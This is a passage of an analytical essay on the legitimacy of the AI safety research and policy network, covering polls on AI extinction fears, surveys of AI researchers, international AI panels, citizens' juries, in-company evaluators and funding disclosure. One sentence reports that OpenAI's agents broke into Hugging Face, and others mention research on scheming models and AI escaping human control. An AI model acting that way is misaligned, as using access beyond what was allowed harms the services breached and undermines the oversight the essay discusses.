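Defenders of the network reply that close ties make research faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that recruiting somebody he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in advanced AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review, the usual alternative, also has serious faults. The work is unpaid and difficult, and so many overworked academics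 had begun giving it to ChatGPT that a major machine-learning conference condemned the practice.

These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't justify having similar colleagues. A researcher can post a paper online the day it is finished and still ask a sociologist or a hostile academic to read it. The AI professor David Krueger collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual academic venues. One was lack of time, but another was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me", which has nothing to do with speed. Speed can also make mistakes more harmful, because officials in a hurry, as many were in 2023, may act on a finding before anyone outside the group has checked it.

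The network may also be less closed than Transformer's article suggested. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts much slower change. Writers from each have published a joint essay on their common ground, which is a good sign because they disagree about the network's central belief.

### Who noticed the mistakes

A closed group is much less worrying if it reliably corrects itself, and the AI safety network has changed its mind about several important things. Nine of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the network had relied too much on abstract argument, particularly in work by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Researchers have since turned largely to experiments. Evan Hubinger, one of the interviewees, defended the earlier theory, arguing that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on.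 If he is right, the network changed course mainly because such models became available, and critics deserve only some of the credit.

People in the network also used to think that working with governments was pointless. Three interviewees said the network had long underestimated how much public support and new laws could reduce the danger, and one of them, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of government among rationalists. By the time of the Bletchley summit, people from the network were running part of the British government's response.

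Most of the critics who helped correct the network were at least partly insiders. Google DeepMind cut back some of its own work on mechanistic interpretability in 2025. Sara Hooker, who criticised the computing threshold that several governments adopted, had co-written a paper that discussed it. Summerfield and his colleagues worked for the British government's AI Security Institute, which people from the network had helped set up. Terrace was also an insider, as he had hoped to prove that apes could talk. People inside a field know where its evidence is weak, and colleagues find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant or hostile. Summerfield and his colleagues also noted that researchers studying scheming were already using more control conditions and statistics, and that some had begun to register their study plans in advance.

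Independent checking still seems to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. This was a small pilot in which Navaie did all the coding, and even if the papers were a random sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28 per cent. The measure is also harsh, since other researchers may not have had time to replicate a new paper. But the researchers could have asked outsiders to audit or test their claims before publishing.

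The network has mostly corrected mistakes about methods and tactics, which a failed experiment or a new technology could reveal. No experiment could show in the same way that the network had put the wrong danger first or failed to consult the right people. Its record of correcting itself is therefore a reason to trust its technical findings more than its choice of priorities.

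## Whether the public and other experts share the agenda

Defenders of the AI safety network can respond to the charge that it chose the wrong danger by arguing that most people would have chosen the same one. If they are right, it matters less who chose. Polls from 2026 give good evidence both that most Americans worry about losing control of AI and that few put that worry first.

### How many people fear extinction

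In September 2026 Public First, a London polling firm (not the American campaign group Public First Action), surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17 per cent called this "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. One person who puts the chance at one in twenty and another who puts it at one in three might both say "moderate", so these respondents may not agree on much.

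Other pollsters worded their questions differently and got different numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of people who were concerned, while *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) uses a poll by the magazine The Argument and gives the share who thought extinction likely.

| Source | Sample and date | Question | Result |
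|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher; 37% significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat; 38% very |
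| Jain | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |

If we leave out the people who chose a mild answer, the Politico and Quinnipiac figures are nearly the same, at 37 and 38 per cent. The Argument's figure may be lower because "likely" is a strong word, or because its pollsters asked in early June. Public First asked within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, while company leaders were calling for a slowdown, so its poll may have measured fear at a peak. A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans are seriously afraid of extinction and that many more are uneasy.

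The public's general attitude to AI is easier to establish than its view of the safety agenda. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

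The answer options also affect how radical respondents look, so advocates of a pause and advocates of milder rules could each find a poll to quote. When Politico offered two options, 48 per cent preferred pausing development because AI is already "good enough", and 31 per cent preferred continuing it for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

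Nearly all of this polling is American. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 about AI's growing role in daily life, about half of Americans and Brazilians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. The question didn't mention extinction, so the results show only that American levels of worry aren't universal. Still, people who say AI threatens the survival of all humanity can't use American polls to show that people in other countries agree.

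### What people put first

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody. He said he didn't know where AI would end up and couldn't do anything to control it.

Many Americans seem to worry about both human control of AI and protection for workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But respondents could rate both as highly important without choosing between them.

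Catastrophic risk ranks much lower when pollsters make people choose between issues. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but a quarter of all voters thought so and still left AI out of their top two issues. This means that only about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 6 per cent of all voters.Ihinking extinction likely therefore made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue. Some voters who thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher may, like Theusch, see nothing they can do about it. Others may have been expressing a general dislike of AI rather than a considered forecast.

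Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a similar result from a poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI. The result is more believable because he had no reason to want AI to come last.

Low rankings for AI as a whole weaken the case of everyone who wants Congress to deal with it, including the AI ethics community. A more serious problem for the safety network is that existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. People raise jobs much more readily. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65 per cent of 2,064 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025),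 people who thought AI unsafe explained why in their own words, and their main reasons were false information, malicious use and weak regulation.

Malicious use is hard to assign to either camp. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent more about AI agents doing harm on their own. This doesn't necessarily count against the network, because many of its members also work on the danger that somebody will use AI to build a biological weapon. The poll question didn't separate that danger from fraud or deepfakes.

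### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers outside the network could support its priorities even if voters don't. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories.

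| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

O'Donovan and his colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety agenda, but the figure is low partly because they divided the answers so finely. They put alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but about as large as the biggest single category. The results don't support the AI ethics community's agenda either, since respondents named bias only slightly more often than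 existential risk. Hardly anyone named the lack of public participation, which many critics of the network consider its main fault.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier, more famous survey, in which AI Impacts, an organisation concerned with existential risk, asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They object that it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The criticism is fair, because someone who writes face recognition software has no obvious skill at forecasting extinction. But the earlier result is compatible with the newer one. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and a researcher can think extinction has a one in ten chance and still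 worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Many voters in The Argument's poll held a similar combination of beliefs.

Neither survey can show what researchers think now. O'Donovan and his colleagues did their fieldwork two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and their analysis covers only about 4 per cent of the people they invited. They conclude that policymakers should work on risks of "clear concern" rather than speculate about future ones. This doesn't follow from the survey, since a danger can need early attention even if few people call it their biggest worry.

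The researchers partly agreed with the network on other questions. About half thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Two-thirds wanted to hold the people who create AI systems responsible for the effects. A majority thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities, a view critics of the network would share.

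The biggest disagreements were about how much good AI will do and who should have it. About 87 per cent of the researchers thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Most of the researchers also wanted advanced models to be open source, whereas many in the safety network fear that anyone could then remove a model's safeguards. But the researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

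### Trust in the people giving the warning

Many Americans who accept the warnings don't trust the companies that issue some of them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, however, about half thought that company leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe that Dario Amodei fears what Anthropic is building and still not want him to decide what to do about it.

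The public doesn't trust politicians much more. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Yet in an earlier Quinnipiac survey, published in March 2026, 74 per cent said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. So people want action from institutions they don't much trust, which could be an opening for independent experts. Americans want scientists to have a large say in policy, but not to decide it alone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that they would give science 57 per cent of the attention in policy debates and public values 42 per cent.

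None of these figures measures trust in the nonprofits and think tanks that make up much of the network. People who distrust the companies may well distrust these groups too, since some of their staff used to work at the companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, told an interviewer that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

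### Agreement is not authorisation

Polls show broad support for doing something about AI, but the network's influence has been greatest over the details. Sharing the public's goal doesn't give experts the right to decide how to pursue it. A voter who fears AI hasn't authorised RAND to draft a licensing law, and probably has no opinion on whether its threshold should be 10^26 operations.

The voters in Bores's poll said the American public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. This is weak evidence of what they want, because few people would choose the billionaires. Their answer also doesn't specify how the public would decide, and a voter could think electing a senator who listens to experts is enough.

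People may campaign for an agenda even if most others don't share it. In 1961 most Americans disapproved of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, but the riders had every right to continue. Popular support matters more when the network claims to speak for others and officials must decide how much weight to give it.

That claim is weaker if the network created the opinions it cites, and there is some reason to suspect it did. Experiments have found that headlines about existential risk make readers think AI is somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, and groups in the network organised the most prominent public warnings of 2023.

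But the trend since then doesn't look like the work of one campaign. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. The network's arguments could have reached mostly liberals, but it seems more likely that people were also taking cues from their parties, as President Trump was dismissing the danger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a similar split in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, this confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans.

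Nolan and Forlini cite the Politico poll to suggest that sentiment against AI grew after the administration began attacking effective altruism. A single poll can't show growth, and other events, such as Coxon's resignation, could explain any increase.

Even if the network did change people's minds, persuasion is a normal part of democracy. Persuasion becomes a problem when the audience can't find out who is paying for it or doesn't hear opposing arguments, and the industry's undisclosed payments to influencers were worse in this respect than a signed open letter. But a network that has persuaded people can't then cite their agreement as fully independent support.

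### Whether to give up control of the message

Some advocates now think the network must attract people with other worries about AI. Transformer's article argues that safety advocates should let "normies", slang for people outside a subculture, help shape the message. In March 2026 a protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could bring out hundreds of protesters, but that talk of extinction would not. He thinks Congress will act on AI in any case and that whichever groups organise will decide what it does.

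The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He fears that a movement that takes up every issue will drop existential risk from its agenda, and that popular demands such as a ban on new data centres may make poor policy. He thinks the network's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

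The polls give both Leicht and McCoy some support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so Leicht is right that the network doesn't need a mass movement to make its basic demand popular. McCoy can reply that politicians pay more attention to issues that decide votes, and AI came last of 13 issues. His argument seems stronger when industry groups are spending heavily on the other side, because politicians can easily ignore vague support.

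Public campaigning has other risks. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk online and posted messages in a forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with its head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence one might expect, and argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence.

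Sherman still wants to reach parents and people living near data centres, but he describes their concerns as "side roads" to his main concern, existential risk. A coalition on those terms might win more votes without making the network more representative. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety and grew up in India, asked how people who leave out those affected could "know how I feel". To meet his objection, the network would have to let its new allies change its priorities, including in ways that leave less time for work on extinction risk. Leicht worries about that, and it would be a real loss if the network is right about the danger.

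## What wider membership and open procedures can repair

Sharing control would take time and might make the AI safety network less focused, so its members can reasonably ask what they would gain. Outsiders might trust the network more, and its advice might improve, but either could happen without the other. Researchers know more about the effect on trust than about the effect on advice, because they can test trust with surveys.

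### What makes people trust an international body

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States on how much confidence they had in the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. Some people first read a favourable sentence, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Because the researchers chose at random who read what, they could attribute differences in confidence to the sentences.

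All six kinds of sentence raised confidence, by between 0.26 and 0.53 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A sentence about efficient decisions raised it by 0.46 points, about as much as one about open meetings (0.43) and more than one about every country having an equal say (0.26). So people seem to want competence and speed as well as inclusion, and a body that gave up one for the other might gain little trust.

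A later experiment tested several qualities at once. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, showed about 4,000 Germans and Americans pairs of imaginary organisations and asked them to rate their confidence in each from 1 to 9.

| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
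| Information about decision-making is public, not confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| All countries benefit equally, not some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems, not few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over its members, not limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

In both the United States and Germany, participation and openness mattered more to people's confidence than results did. But the experiment used imaginary organisations, whose failures harm nobody, so it may understate how much people would mind if a real one failed. Good design also had a limited effect. Predicted confidence rose from about 4.3 with the least popular combination of features to 6 with the most popular in the United States, and from 4.2 to 5.9 in Germany.

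Experiments in Germany and Britain on cross-border air pollution suggest that Schmidt was a little too pessimistic in thinking that a fair and open process would persuade hardly anyone to forgive bad results. Participants were less tolerant of poor results when the process was also poor, while the promise of good results hardly changed their opinion of the process. This matters for AI safety, where good results are hard to see because they consist of disasters that don't happen.

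But openness doesn't raise trust everywhere. In the four-country experiment, none of the sentences tested had a statistically significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change, partly because splitting the sample by subject made effects harder to detect. Many people also may not see a problem to begin with. Ghassim surveyed around 42,000 people in 17 countries for *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* and found that most did not consider global governance highly undemocratic.

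People also don't seem to mind much how powerful an international body is. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, described a climate agreement to Germans and Americans. In some versions, a majority of countries could outvote the rest, or decisions took effect without a vote in the national legislature. People understood that their country would lose control, but on average they didn't consider these versions less legitimate. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that extensive power reduced confidence, but only slightly.

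### Experiments about AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment on AI with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government to industry regulation and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong and varied by country. For example, Brazilians slightly preferred industry self-regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

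Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary who helps write the rules or how open the process is, so their results can't show whether an inclusive process would make people trust AI rules more. But the results are relevant to the worry that outsiders would weaken the safety agenda, because people with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job cared less about putting safety first than others did. A broader membership might therefore want stricter rules than the network does, though probably on other subjects, since the study's proposals concerned workplaces, police forces and armies, not extinction.

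Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and reported the results in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. All three work at RAND, which has taken Open Philanthropy money for AI research. Among respondents who chose a type of body, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. But the most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues count the people who gave it as having no opinion, although some may have distrusted every option.

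The type of expert matters too. In an experiment with 2,546 Finns in early 2025, people rated a report about 8 points more likely to be true on a 100-point scale when it came from university researchers rather than the government. Reports from think tanks got no such benefit, and people were less keen for the government to act on them. Many Finnish think tanks have ties to political parties, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, the network could gain trust by working more through universities and less through think tanks, without giving the public more say. That would improve its perceived legitimacy but not necessarily its right to influence anyone.

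### The International AI Safety Report

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a commission, similar to the IPCC, to establish what experts agree on about advanced AI. Five of the eleven people who wrote it worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. The paper identified politics and the shortage of research to assess as likely obstacles. Two bodies now do roughly this job, and they handle the politics differently.

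| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments and international organisations name an advisory panel | Anyone could apply; the UN Secretary-General proposed 40 people |
| Who chooses the writers | The chair | The General Assembly appoints the panel |
| Who has the last word | The chair and the writers | The panel |
| Support | The British government | UN staff and voluntary contributions |

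Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated people to its advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to change. They published the first full edition in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, and the second in February 2026.

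Wider membership mainly improves throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process, since people from outside the network can object before publication. It may also have broadened the agenda. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, jobs, privacy, copyright, environmental costs and the loss of human control over AI, and it described wide disagreement among experts about how likely that loss is. The writers might have covered all this without outside nominees, but the report is much harder to dismiss as one movement's view than a paper from a single think tank.

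Because the writers have the final say, the report takes less time to produce than the IPCC's assessments, which take several years, and no government can delete a section it finds awkward. But a government can also more easily disown a report it never approved. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

Consultation with the advisory panel could become a formality if members' names lent authority to a text they had been unable to change. Readers could judge whether this had happened if the writers published every comment with a reply, as the IPCC does. Publishing dissent also helps, as when the interim report of May 2024 recorded an objection from Ireland's nominee, who feared that its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Such a note is easy to add, and it lets officials see that members who agreed on the rest of the text did not all agree on its tone.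 But editors still have to decide which dissent deserves space, as the South African government showed when it gave attention to people who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel does more for input legitimacy, at least among governments. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 seats. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

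Many of the countries that had belonged to none of the main AI initiatives therefore had a vote on who would assess the science. This is a gain for them, but it doesn't give their citizens a say, and some of the governments that voted aren't democratic. In the four-country experiment, an equal say for countries also raised confidence less than any other quality did.

Under its rules, the panel should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and should produce a summary report each year. The first was due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, about five months after its members were appointed. A new panel can probably summarise published research in that time, but it can't do much to resolve disputes about that research. The panel also depends on voluntary contributions, so governments or donors could gain influence by paying for the work they favour.

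American opposition is the biggest drawback. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and it will be hard for a panel that the US rejects to affect what they do. The network avoids this problem by working through a few friendly governments, but this leaves out everyone else. If the panel's reports led only to speeches at a UN meeting, its broad membership would give poorer countries a place in the process but no influence over AI.

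### Citizens' assemblies

Neither body includes ordinary members of the public. In a citizens' assembly, or a citizens' jury if it is small, people chosen partly by lot receive evidence, have time to consider it, and make recommendations.

Two English juries considered a difficult question about AI in early 2019. Many AI systems can give accurate answers but can't explain them, and the organisers wanted to know when people would rather have a less accurate system that could. The money came from Britain's data protection regulator and a health research centre. The juries worked as follows:

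1. The organisers recruited 18 people for each jury, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, to resemble the wider population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.
2. Over five days, the jurors learned about AI and the law. They heard one expert argue for accuracy and another argue for explanations.
3. They compared three imaginary systems. One was right 75 per cent of the time and explained itself fully, one was right 85 per cent of the time and explained itself partly, and one was right 95 per cent of the time and explained nothing.
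4. They discussed four uses, which were diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation scheme.
5. They voted on each use and gave their reasons.

The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases but valued explanations at least as much in the other two. One reason is that a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to do differently or whether to complain. The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, used the findings in their guidance to organisations on how the setting should affect what they explain.

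This is decent evidence that ordinary people can contribute to a technical discussion. The jurors didn't need to know how to build an AI system, because the question was which of two good things to give up. The same is true of many questions about catastrophic risk, such as how much surveillance people would accept to prevent an attack or how long they would wait for new medicines if slower development were safer. Citizens are much less likely to improve an estimate of whether a particular AI system could escape human control.

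Small juries can't represent everyone, however. If organisers choose n people at random, the chance that they miss a group that makes up a share p of the population is

(1 − p)^n

A randomly chosen jury of 18 has about a 40 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. Organisers can set quotas to prevent this, but only for characteristics they have thought of, and they can't make people accept an invitation.

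Larger assemblies are expensive. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 had 108 members and cost about £520,000. Parliament paid less than a quarter of this, and two charitable foundations, one of them a large funder of climate campaigns, paid the rest. An AI assembly that depended on Coefficient Giving would face the same objection that critics already raise about the network. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists alternatives, including local discussions that follow a common plan and a body that pays existing assemblies to consider AI. A standing assembly on climate change, for instance, could consider AI's effects on the environment.

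A citizens' assembly can easily become symbolic if it meets too late or if nobody has to respond to its recommendations. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. EU negotiators had agreed on the contents of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could still influence how governments applied the law and what they did next, but not the law's main terms.

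Participants notice when they have no real say. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who could neither explain their views nor see how others had voted called the process hollow. Others who could see the votes found the result more legitimate. But one participant admitted to judging the process by its outcome, saying "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". An official who plans to reject most of an assembly's advice may therefore lose less trust by not holding one. It is better to promise in advance to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any rejection.

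### Evaluators inside the companies

Scientific panels and citizens' juries both rely on what AI companies choose to reveal. Since October 2026, two companies have let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope.

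These arrangements deal with the lack of information that makes accountability difficult. They don't widen membership much, because METR and Apollo already belong to the network. They may also make the network more insular, since evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will get to know them better. That is worth accepting if the evaluators discover things nobody outside could, as METR did when it checked Anthropic's August risk report.

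Unlike METR, the consulting firm Accenture takes payment from Anthropic for its evaluations. Payment by a company isn't always a problem. American national banks pay fees that fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that examines them, but this arrangement is set by law, and a bank can't cancel an examination because it dislikes the findings. AI evaluators lack this protection for their independence because Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements with them.

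The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but may require narrow redactions. OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. In METR's November report on Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and the network has particular reason to accept it because it fears faster progress elsewhere. But a company with something to hide could say the same, and readers can't check the claim without seeing the redacted evidence.

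An evaluator could at least state how much the hidden evidence affected its conclusion and whether it agreed with each redaction. A better arrangement would let a government official or neutral referee read the unredacted version and settle disputes. Otherwise the companies may get credit for openness while keeping the most important evidence to themselves. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish, so "independent evaluation" of a model may mean very different things.

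### Disclosing who pays

Congressional offices could list the funders and previous employers of their fellows at very little cost, and think tanks could print their main donors on each paper just as cheaply. Listing the fellows' funders would answer part of the objection to the fellowships, that constituents couldn't easily learn who was paying. Current disclosure rules have large gaps. The House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not grants from private foundations. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, which journalists used to trace much of the network's money, but other charities needn't name their donors publicly.

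Deviatko, Sheremet and colleagues (2025) found in a nationally representative survey in Russia that details of funding and affiliation changed how plausible people thought scientific results were. Readers may reject a sound result because they dislike the donor, but trusting a weak one because they didn't know about the donor would be just as bad.

Disclosure can also make advisers behave worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. The advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers perhaps felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. So even when a network publishes a list of its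 donors, someone independent still needs to be able to check its work.

### Balancing the advice

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 already requires committees that advise the president or federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, and generally to meet in public and release their documents. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that President Trump's commission on policing had broken this law, partly because all its members came from law enforcement. The commission had to print a notice of the violation with its report, which is a mild penalty but a useful warning to readers.

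The act wouldn't have covered the best-known cases of the network's influence. It doesn't apply to Congress, where the fellows worked and where Jeff Alstott sent his licensing proposal, and it generally doesn't cover a single organisation giving its own advice, as RAND did to the White House. The Department of Homeland Security can also exempt committees from the act, and in 2024 it used that power to set up an AI safety board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board also included several civil rights leaders, so officials may seek balance even when they don't have to.

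Congress could adopt a modest version of this. A committee that received a detailed proposal from one group could ask a rival group to comment before its staff started drafting. That might take a few weeks, a delay that matters little for a licensing law but more in an emergency. It would improve throughput legitimacy, and perhaps output legitimacy, because critics are good at finding mistakes. A committee could still fake balance by choosing a weak opponent or one who disagrees only about details. Congressional staff could make this harder by letting the proposal's critics, not its supporters, choose who replies.

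### Standards for research

Outsiders can check the network's research only if researchers provide enough evidence. In 2026, Navaie proposed a code of eight principles to make safety research easier to audit. It includes four levels of disclosure, which let researchers have a claim checked without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets. It also includes a procedure for deciding disputes about what is too dangerous to publish, which would be useful for judging the redactions in METR's reports. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, only one met the standard for transparency, and only four reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under attack.

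Navaie also tested whether people could apply the code consistently, using eight papers. Agreement between the scorers, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.79:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For instance, if the people scoring the papers would have agreed half the time by chance, they actually agreed about 90 per cent of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that people score papers alike, not that following the code would make research more reliable.

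The code's main drawback is that it slows publication. A team that waits for an outside check may publish after a rival that doesn't, so few teams will want to go first. To address this, Navaie proposes that conferences, funders and laboratories apply the standards. The concentration of the network's money is usually a problem, but it could help here because Coefficient Giving could make independent checks a condition of its grants and pay for them. If it also chose the checkers, though, they would have the same funder as the researchers. Researchers could also fill in a scoring form without changing how they work.

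The code improves output legitimacy by making findings more likely to be right, and throughput legitimacy by making them easier to challenge. It does nothing for input legitimacy, because even a perfectly audited paper can be about a danger that most people would rank fourth.

### Seeking less power

All these remedies put checks on the network's influence. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a personal essay that its members should also want less of it. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people who already worry about AI for jobs and grants, and keeping research secret. He accepted that every movement does some of this, but thought this one did more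 than most because its members care a great deal about results, feel that time is short, and focus on elites.

Ngo expected other people to resist because they can't easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who gains power. He thought this was a sensible way for them to protect themselves. He also expected the struggle for control over AI to attract people much better at winning such struggles than AI researchers are. He therefore recommended work that informs the public or keeps power from becoming too concentrated. He wanted the network to care less about whether decision-makers already feared AI and more about whether they were competent, since competent people would come to see the danger as the evidence grew. He warned against believing that it is one's own job to ensure everything goes well, because people who believe this tend to try to control everyone else.

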